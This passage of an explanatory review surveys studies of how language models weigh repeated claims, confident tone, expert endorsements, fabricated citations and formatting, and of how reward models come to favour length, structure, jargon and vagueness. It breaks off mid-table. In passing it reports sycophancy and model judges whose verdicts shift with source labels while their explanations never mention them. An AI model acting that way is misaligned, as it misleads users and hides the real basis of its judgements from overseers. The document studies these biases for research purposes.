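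When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so the ratings alone would not have revealed this pattern.

### Believing more or rating everything higher

If a model rates a repeated claim as more true, it may be giving repeated claims higher ratings for everything. People often like familiar things more, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. To check, researchers can also ask the model to rate how interesting or important the claim is. If repetition raises the truth rating but not the others, the effect is specific to truth.

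*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) used this control with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements and then another 32, half of which were repeats. They rated how true, how interesting, how important, or how sad or cheerful each statement was. GPT-3 retained nothing between prompts, so the second prompt listed the statements it had already rated.

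When the first rating had been for something other than truth, repetition raised truth ratings in both groups and left the other three kinds of rating unchanged. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Less plausible statements gained more. If r is a statement's rating when new, the line that best fits GPT-3's ratings of repeated statements is

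rating when repeated = r + 0.54 − 0.18 × (r − 3.5)

A statement that GPT-3 rated 2 when new would get about 2.8 when repeated, while one rated 5 would get about 5.3.

Repetition had no effect when participants had already rated a statement for truth. For people, this is consistent with the small effect that Ye and colleagues found after an initial truth judgement. The reason may be simpler for GPT-3, because its earlier truth rating was in the prompt and it could give the same number again.

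Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four newer but small models on the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and 15 others appeared only once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

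| Rating | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.977 | +1.012 | +0.097 | −0.041 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.607 | +1.184 | −0.149 | +0.003 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.083 | +0.534 | −0.107 | −0.256 |
| Sentiment | +0.699 | +0.380 | −0.322 | −0.080 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute the rise in Qwen's truth ratings to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more. Llama had a small increase that was specific to truth, and GPT-5-nano had none.

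Gemma and Qwen differ less than these labels suggest. Subtracting the average change in the other three ratings from the change in truth leaves 0.51 for Gemma, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-5-nano. By this rough measure, Qwen also had an increase specific to truth, about as large as Llama's. The ratings also aren't fully independent, since a model might rate a claim as more important because it now treats the claim as true. Whatever the cause, Qwen rated repeated claims a full point truer, which would mislead anyone who relied on its truth ratings.

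The experiment has other limits as a test of belief. The models were imitating social media users, so they may have been reproducing how they expect people to behave. The surrounding posts accounted for about as much of the variation in their ratings as the statements themselves did. GPT-5-nano's resistance to bare repetition may not extend to related models or to other kinds of pressure. Bouleimen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion.

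### Copies and independent reports

A claim that keeps appearing in a feed may come from several people. If so, believing it somewhat more can be justified, depending on how the later reports came about.

Suppose a government record and a social media user disagree about which of two towns a company is based in, and there is no other reason to favour either town. Such records are right 90% of the time and such users 75% of the time. The odds that the user is right are (0.75/0.25) / (0.9/0.1), or one to three, a probability of 25%.

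If the same user posts the claim again, the claim becomes no more likely to be true, because the user would have repeated it whether or not it was true. If a second, equally reliable user looks up the answer independently and agrees, that agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio drops to 1.4 if the second user copies the first user half the time and looks up the answer otherwise. The second user then agrees in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5% of cases when the first user is right, and in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases when the first user is wrong.

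| Second report | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability that the first user is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| Same user again | 1 | 25% |
| Another user, who copies half of the time | 1.4 | 32% |
| Another user, who checks independently | 3 | 50% |

Hassan and Barber showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how truthful the statements were. Seeing a statement a second time raised its rating most, and each further repetition raised it less. The repetitions were only copies, so they added no evidence. Even equally reliable independent reports would each have added the same weight of evidence.

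In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the effect of copies from the effect of additional sources in 13 open models. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, companies and other subjects, so that the models could not already know the answers. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

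The researchers then set a government table against a social media table and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Change to the social media side | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Table shown twice, from two different users | 33.90 |
| Table shown twice, from the same user | 30.04 |
| Table shown once, naming both users as sources | 6.17 |

All 13 models came to favour the social media version whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. Attributing the second copy to a different user added less than four points. When the table appeared once with two users named, the models still favoured the government's version. Most of the apparent deference to a majority was therefore a response to repeated text.

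Ideally, a second user would have mattered, though the small response to one may be defensible, since one social media account could easily have copied the other. Repeating a single user's table should have had no effect, and the 30-point shift it produced has no such justification.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning in writing, so models that can reason first might notice the duplicate more often.

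### Training a model to ignore copies

Because instructions were not enough, Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. They kept a fixed copy of the model, the *teacher*, and showed it only the prompts without repetition. A second copy, the *student*, learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities on those same prompts and on versions in which one table appeared twice. Training minimized

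loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Here D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second removes the influence of the copy.

The training examples used newspapers and individuals as sources. The tests used government agencies and social media users, along with new fictional subjects, so the student could not succeed by memorizing examples. The test prompt also included an instruction to consider the credibility of the sources.

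| | Original model | After training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source: effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against no source: preference for government without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media: effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Government against social media: preference for government without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |

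In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source. In the second, the effect fell by 78.3% and its preference for the government source grew. These figures reflect the training and the instruction together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

The training also lacked examples in which a second, independent source agreed with the first. It did include exact copies from the same source, so the student learned not to count copies, but it did not learn when agreement should count.

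A program could delete exact copies before the model reads them, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. That would work less well on real documents. Twenty newspapers may each reword the same news agency report, so that one source looks like twenty. Two agencies may also measure the same figure separately and publish it in the same words, and deleting one of their reports would remove real evidence.

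## Confident tone and appeals to authority

A repeated report adds evidence only if the second source checked the facts independently. Even with a single report, a speaker can gain influence by sounding sure or citing an expert. In an earlier example, a confident tone had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for a listener who knew nothing else about the claim. Once the listener had found the argument good, the ratio was 1, so the tone added no evidence. People partly follow this pattern when they respond to confidence. Language models are less consistent, because signs of certainty or authority make them more likely to accept a claim in some experiments and less likely in others.

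### The confidence heuristic

The *confidence heuristic* is the tendency to assume that a more confident speaker knows more. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so about 70% of the stocks with an estimate of 70% rose. The other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, partly because they thought that adviser knew more.

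*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea to Thomas and McFadyen, who showed mathematically that the heuristic works well when speaker and listener want the same outcome. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant and only one has heard reports about both options. She will probably speak with more confidence, and her friend does well to follow her even if she never explains why. A used-car dealer also knows more than the customer, but the customer should give the dealer's confidence little weight because the dealer wants to sell the car.

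Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic with pairs of students who had to identify a suspect among nine photographs. One student had a good likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and they could talk but not show each other their pictures. In a pilot study without discussion, people with good likenesses chose the right face 73% of the time, and their confidence averaged 71%. People with poor likenesses nearly always chose wrong faces, and their confidence averaged 38%. In the main experiments, the better-informed student tended to persuade the other. A later experiment with geometric shapes found similar effects face to face and by instant message, so people can apparently convey how much they know through wording alone.

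Confidence can also be informative when interests differ, if speakers pay for being wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that sounding sure commits a speaker to a claim and puts the speaker's reputation at risk. For example, suppose a speaker gains 1 unit by sounding sure and loses 4 units of reputation if the claim turns out to be false. A speaker who gives the claim a probability of p can expect to gain

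1 − 4 × (1 − p)

Suppose speakers expect to gain by sounding confident only when they consider a claim more than 75% likely to be true. A listener can then infer from a confident tone that the speaker considers the claim at least that likely. If there is no penalty for errors, every speaker gains by sounding sure, and the listener can infer nothing from the tone. A model reading an anonymous web page usually can't know whether the writer would be penalized for an error.

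### When confident speakers are wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes a version with two witnesses to a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

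In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence about how well the two match. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) found that trust also depends on the quality of the speaker's evidence. Confident speakers kept people's trust after an error if they had strong evidence, as when a witness mistakes someone for their identical twin, but lost some of it after a correct claim if they had merely been lucky.

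These corrections require someone to discover the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 377 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with help from an adviser who was either always right or always wrong. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and unsure ones about 30%, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the advice in full.

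| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| For a small price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Advisers' confidence had a clear effect only when people got no feedback or had to pay for it. Confidence also discouraged checking. When feedback had a price, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. Overconfident advisers can keep their influence for a long time because the people they mislead are less likely to look for mistakes.

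*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is fairly certain.

A confident voice may be harder to discount than confident words. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, recorded people reading the same product review twice, once normally and once in a way meant to persuade. The persuasive readings tended to be louder and more varied in volume, and they persuaded listeners more. Since the same people read the same words both times, the difference in voice was not evidence about the product. The persuasive readings still worked better when listeners could tell that the speaker was trying to persuade them, because the speaker seemed more confident without seeming less sincere.

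### Certainty markers in older models

Early experiments on models found no simple equivalent of the confidence heuristic. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 different phrases to trivia questions, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let models complete the answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after uncertain phrases and 40% of the time after certain ones. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on one of these sets, at 82% and 79% respectively. These results show that certainty markers affect accuracy, but because the phrases began the model's own answer and no one else had proposed one, they are little evidence of whether models trust confident speakers.

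Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, came closer by giving models a claim before the question, with or without the word "Definitely". They measured the claim's effect by how much it changed the probabilities of the model's possible answers:

persuasion score = sum over answers a of P(a | claim) × ln[P(a | claim) / P(a)]

The score is zero if the claim doesn't change the probabilities of the answers. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. "Definitely" tended to raise the score for yes-or-no questions, but not for open questions such as what a country's capital is. Du and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have associated "definitely" with "yes". The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, since a claim that lowered the probability of "yes"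 from 0.5 to 0.2 would also score 0.19. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the models believed the claim more.

### EoBench

A newer benchmark, EoBench, covers many more ways of expressing a belief and measures whether a model accepts the claim. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) describe it in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each right answer with a wrong one of the same kind, and phrased each false claim in 19 ways, producing 65,778 statements. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

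After a statement such as "The capital of France is London", the researchers asked each model whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. They counted the model as accepting the statement only if it answered "no" about Paris and "yes" about London. The opposite answers meant that it had kept its original belief. Using both questions prevents a general preference for "yes" or "no" from looking like a belief. The main measure was

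acceptance rate = accepted / (accepted + kept)

If a model accepts 30 statements, keeps its original belief about 50, and gives inconsistent answers about 20, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, because the rate excludes inconsistent answers. Du, Wastl and colleagues considered only facts that a model got right when asked without the false statement. They also dropped two models that knew too few of the facts, leaving 16 models.

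They then ranked the 19 phrasings within each model, tested which ones ranked unusually high or low on average, and found that ten did. The last column of the table gives a judgement about how a careful reader should treat each phrasing.

| Phrasing | Example | Persuaded models | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | London might be the capital | Less | Yes, the speaker is unsure |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't Germany's capital, London would be France's | Less | Yes, it doesn't assert the claim |
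| Belief report | My brother believes it's London | Less | Yes, the speaker doesn't vouch for the claim |
| Question | Isn't London the capital? | Less | Somewhat, the speaker may really be asking |
| Appeal to authority | According to the World Factbook, it's London | More | Yes, if the source really says so |
| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital | More | Not as evidence |
| Command | Remember that London is the capital | More | No |
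| Formal tone | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London | More | Very little |
| Tone for a child | Okay sweetie, so the capital is London | More | No |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that it's London | More | No |

The models were right to give less weight to hedges, counterfactuals and belief reports. Their response to authority is harder to judge. The World Factbook is a good source on capitals, and a model's memory can be out of date. But a reader who is sure that the capital is Paris should suspect that a statement citing the World Factbook for a different capital misquotes it. A command or a tone meant for a child gives no reason to believe the claim, yet both ranked among the most persuasive phrasings. Statements with "definitely" were among neither the most nor the least persuasive, so explicit certainty was less persuasive than several phrasings that don't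 mention it.

Some of these results may reflect cooperation rather than belief. If someone says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" can be a sensible answer within the supposition. A model might also treat "Remember that" as an instruction to follow. Some phrasings also changed more than the tone. One child-directed example asks where the French king lives, although France has no king.

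Larger Llama and Gemma models generally accepted fewer false statements. The instruction-tuned Qwen models showed no such trend and had high acceptance rates at most sizes. Instruction-tuned models usually accepted no more false statements than their untuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B accepted 18.1% more. Du, Wastl and colleagues did not test frontier models, and the differences between model families make it hard to extrapolate the results to frontier models. All the statements were false, so a model that ignored everything it read would have had a perfect score.

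### Endorsements from experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied a speaker's expertise while leaving the wording almost unchanged. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying which answer a certain kind of person thought was correct. In medicine, this person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The models were generally more likely to follow the endorsement when the person had more expertise, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong.

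One model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical set correctly without help. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered this by 1.9 percentage points, and a physician's wrong endorsement lowered it by 35.6 points. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident overall. Mammen and colleagues describe this as a bias, but a physician's correct endorsements raised accuracy by 38.1 points. If physicians are right with probability r, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the model's accuracy with a physician's help is

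0.924 × r + 0.187 × (1 − r)

This exceeds 54.3% whenever r is above about 0.48. Physicians would presumably do better than that on medical exam questions, so following them would usually help this model. Deferring to such claims would be harmful if anyone could type "a physician thinks the answer is B" without consulting one.

The same study suggests that models connect expert titles with an expert style of writing. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on answers written like a professor's and answers written like a high-school student's, with neither role named. Subtracting the difference from the model's activity made the model less susceptible to misleading endorsements that did name an expert.

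Expertise should count only for claims that the expert is in a position to assess. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this with statements that sound profound but mean nothing, such as one about the cosmos as an "interface between faith and empathy". An earlier study had asked people in 24 countries to rate the credibility of such statements from 1 to 7 when they came from a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In the sample Guan used for comparison, the average rating was 4.34 for the physicist's statements and 3.69 for the spiritual leader's.

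Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same statements twice, once as themselves and once while imitating the people in the sample. The spiritual leader scored higher than the physicist in ten of the twelve sets of ratings, and the two were about equal in the others. Guan then replaced the spiritual vocabulary with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", leaving the statements just as empty. The physicist now scored higher in ten of the twelve sets, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

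The models seem to have judged whether the wording fitted the speaker's role, so their ratings may partly reflect that fit rather than whether the statement is true. Neither speaker can have special knowledge of a meaningless statement, though checking the fit can be a sensible way to assess expertise in other cases. Guan used only two statements in each vocabulary, so other wordings might give different results.

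The models did better when they were given a speaker's record. In another of Guan's experiments, one villager had correctly forecast whether a river would rise or fall in 18 of 20 weeks, and another in 10 of 20. Taken at face value, these records make a new forecast from the first villager 90% likely to be right and one from the second 50% likely, a difference of 40 points. The gap between the models' ratings for the two villagers ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5, so all the models used the record, though some gave it too little weight.

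### Citations to studies that do not exist

A citation normally supports a claim because a reader can look up the source, so a made-up citation only appears to support it. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Another model, which had the right answers, then judged whether each response contained a factual error.

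| Model | Change in errors on true claims with a fabricated citation (percentage points) | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

All seven models made more errors on true claims when a citation was added. This suggests that deference to authority wasn't the only cause, since it should have made the models more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. The first three models in the table seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a fabricated citation, which reduced their errors on false claims but increased them on true ones. Some models showed a similar blanket scepticism when told to check statistics. The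 prestige of the journal made almost no difference, which also suggests that the models weren't simply deferring to authority.

Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. But half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the "real" citations for general-knowledge claims came from unrelated papers. A reader who sees a medical journal cited for a fact about a film has good reason to doubt the citation, though the mismatch is only weak evidence against the fact. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these models would respond to citations that support the claim.

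### Authority and formatting in model judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. According to *Belief in Authority* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested such judges in 2024 by adding fake references to pairs of answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) cites this work for "authority bias", in which references sway the judge, and "beauty bias", in which attractive formatting does. Formatting may deserve some credit in a rating of overall quality, since a bulleted list can make an answer easier to read, but it should not affect a judgement of which answer is correct.

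*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives judges the harder task of recognizing a correct answer when every superficial cue favours the wrong one. A model rewrites wrong answers with fabricated citations and academic jargon, and correct answers in casual, hedged and unformatted language. The test can't isolate the effect of formatting because several features change together. A judge that trusts the correct answer less because of its hedges is also responding to a cue that is normally informative.

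Labels can influence an AI judge even when the answers don't change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o and a Gemini model, both now old, tended to prefer answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an unspecified human, a language model, and an unknown source, in that order. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o's verdicts also shifted by 16% towards whichever answer was dated 2025 rather than 1950, while Gemini's shifted by 4%.

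The judges explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels, so reading their explanations would not have revealed the bias. A label might be useful to a judge that can't assess an answer, but a judge that has read both answers should give it much less weight.

*Belief in Authority* argues that tests with inserted references or titles are unrealistic and usually measure only a single response. In a longer discussion, a model could ask for reasons or notice that an expert keeps making mistakes. However, researchers know that the inserted references and titles carry no information about the answer, which is much harder to establish in a natural conversation.

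### How this differs from sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can look like deference to confidence or authority, because a user who says "I'm a doctor, and I'm certain this is safe" sounds sure, claims expertise and reveals a preferred answer. A researcher could separate these influences by having the user report a confident expert's claim but say they hope the expert is wrong. A model that defers to experts would tend to accept the claim, while a sycophantic model would tend to reject it.

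Mammen and colleagues used endorsements from a third person, so sycophancy toward the user is less likely to explain their results. In EoBench, the user made the false statements, so some of the models' agreement, especially with emotional appeals, could be sycophancy.

A confident tone can make a model less likely to agree with the user. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", even if X is false. When the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident, the five largest models answered correctly at least 73% of the time. When the user claimed to be 100% confident of something false, these models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points.

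The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering whether the user believed it. When the researchers told them not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I am certain". The models were resisting the false claim, whereas a sycophantic model would readily have agreed that the user believed it.

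## Where the sensitivity comes from

Three things could explain why cues influence language models. Models may learn from human text that certain styles go with truth. Preference training may reward whatever impressed the people who rated answers. Or models may have no human-like bias, and their answers may be so unstable that almost any irrelevant change to a prompt can alter them.

| Explanation | Before preference training | Direction of the effect | What should change the effect |
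|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from text | Already present | Towards styles that accompanied truth | How often each style is accurate in the training text |
| Learned from ratings | Weak or absent | Towards styles that raters chose | The ratings |
| Instability | May be present | No consistent direction | Averaging over many versions of a prompt |

More than one of these could be right, since a photograph and a physician's title may not work in the same way.

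### Learning which sources to trust

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, but its style can still help a model predict it. An encyclopedia article about Cleopatra is a better guide to what other texts say about her than a joke on a message board. A model that learns more from encyclopedic text than from jokes should therefore predict other text more accurately.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training can produce this habit. They fine-tuned a model on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random alias. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, and the answer would be "queen". Separate training examples defined the aliases, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings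 of letters, one used only for definitions that fitted the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

The researchers then trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about these aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable string. The strings meant nothing at the start, so the model must have learned from the earlier examples which one to trust. The difference was small, but it grew with the size of the model and the reliability of the strings. If the "reliable" string was right only half the time, the strings made no difference. If it was right 95% of the time, and the other string was wrong equally often, the model gave more weight to the string than to the evidence of whether an individual definition fitted the answers.

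This experiment is about what a model absorbs in training, not how it weighs evidence in a prompt. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached the definitions to the questions, as in a prompt, the model used them but did not show the effect. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a completely new string than from those with the reliable string. The researchers could not explain this result.

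Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, used real styles instead of random strings. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in a newspaper-style biography, and in Paris in one written like a novel that begins "Once upon a time". After training on both, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper's version a higher probability 63.9% of the time. It also favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time, but had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

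Li and colleagues then tried to change the preference by adding neutrally written biographies of some of the invented people. Each agreed with either the newspaper or the novel. They tested the model on other invented people, who had no added biographies. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the added texts supported both styles equally, and the model came to prefer novels when nine out of ten supported the novels. It had apparently learned how often each style agreed with other texts and applied this to new cases. They did this in fine-tuning, however, so the results don't show directly how the original preference arose in pretraining.

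A claim can also agree with other texts and still be false. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability shared between it and all the possible wrong ones. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. A style that usually accompanies the same false claims might therefore earn as much trust as one that usually accompanies true claims.

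For a model to treat a writer who is accurate on one topic as reliable on another, accurate writers also need to have something in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained small models on equations from simulated writers, who used either the right or the wrong meaning of each operation. When some writers were accurate about everything, the model predicted that a writer who had been accurate about three operations would be accurate about a fourth. When each writer was accurate about different operations, the model's predictions showed no clear pattern. Each equation named its writer, so the model didn't have to identify writers by style, as it would have to in real text.

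### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by training OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, making twelve models. They measured 32 biases, including framing and anchoring, by comparing each model's answers with and without something that tends to bias people.

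If biases come from the instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. The researchers measured this with the *silhouette score*:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

For each model, a is its average distance from the models in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are distinct, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains little.

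| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but its score of 0.104 is still low. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. A similar comparison of models based on Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same pattern.

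Instruction tuning also mattered. On one test of whether a believable conclusion affects judgements of an argument's validity, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the tuning data were swapped, most of the models kept the direction associated with their base. This suggests that pretraining set the direction of the bias, which became apparent after tuning.

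The study has two limits as evidence that biases come from text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so architecture may explain some of the difference. Itzhak and colleagues also swapped instruction data, not human preferences between answers, so the result doesn't show how much preference training contributes. *Reward models*, which predict those preferences, seem to depend on their base models too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models had different value biases even when the preference data came from the same source and was equal in amount.

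### How a reward model learns a style

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one people preferred. The model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). Preference training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

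Suppose people choose a bulleted answer over an unbulleted one 65.5% of the time, and the reward model can detect only bullets. The best fit gives bullets a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A language model trained on these scores gets a higher reward by using bullets in every answer, even when people would have preferred prose.

People may have chosen the bulleted answers because those answers were also more accurate. If so, a reward model that measured accuracy perfectly would give no bonus for bullets, just as a listener who has checked an argument should ignore the speaker's tone. But real reward models measure accuracy imperfectly, so they can still reward a style that correlates with accuracy.

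### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

The 65.5% figure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train four reward models. Jargon gave a smaller advantage. When only one answer contained it, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then tested how the reward models responded to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

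The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. People also liked structure, so the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only 12.6% of the structure pairs, but they differed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Averaged across the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with reward model preference.

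Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data. Part of this amplification may come from how they counted preferences. If people choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, the reward bonus for jargon that best fits their choices is only about 0.18. But when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus makes the one with jargon score higher every time. A small bonus can also have a large effect when developers use a reward model to pick the best of several similar answers.

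The preference for vagueness counts against the idea that models simply inherit a human taste for vivid detail. The vague answers made many broad claims (for example, that exercise "supports health") instead of a few specific ones. The researchers suggest that raters may penalize vague claims less because these are harder to disprove.

To correct this, they added training examples that count against each feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one.

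| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The increases for structure and agreement were overcorrections, because the original models had not favoured these features more than people did. In the added examples, the feature always appears in the losing answer, which trains a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it.

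These results are about what models learn to write, which may differ from how they evaluate what they read. A reward model that scores jargon highly could train a language model to use jargon without training it to treat claims containing jargon as more credible. In Pradhan and Goley's experiments, misapplied jargon had almost no effect on models' estimates. The link is more direct when a preference model judges other models' answers, because its preferences then determine the verdict.

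### One model at four stages of training

Pradhan and Goley also compared versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. As in their main experiment, an analyst disagreed with three other sources. The Source Preference Index is 0 if the analyst has no influence and 1 if the model adopts the analyst's figure. The table shows how much higher the index was with one form of the analyst's message than with another.

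| Latest stage of training | Sound method over figure alone | Sound method over misapplied jargon | Valid over impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
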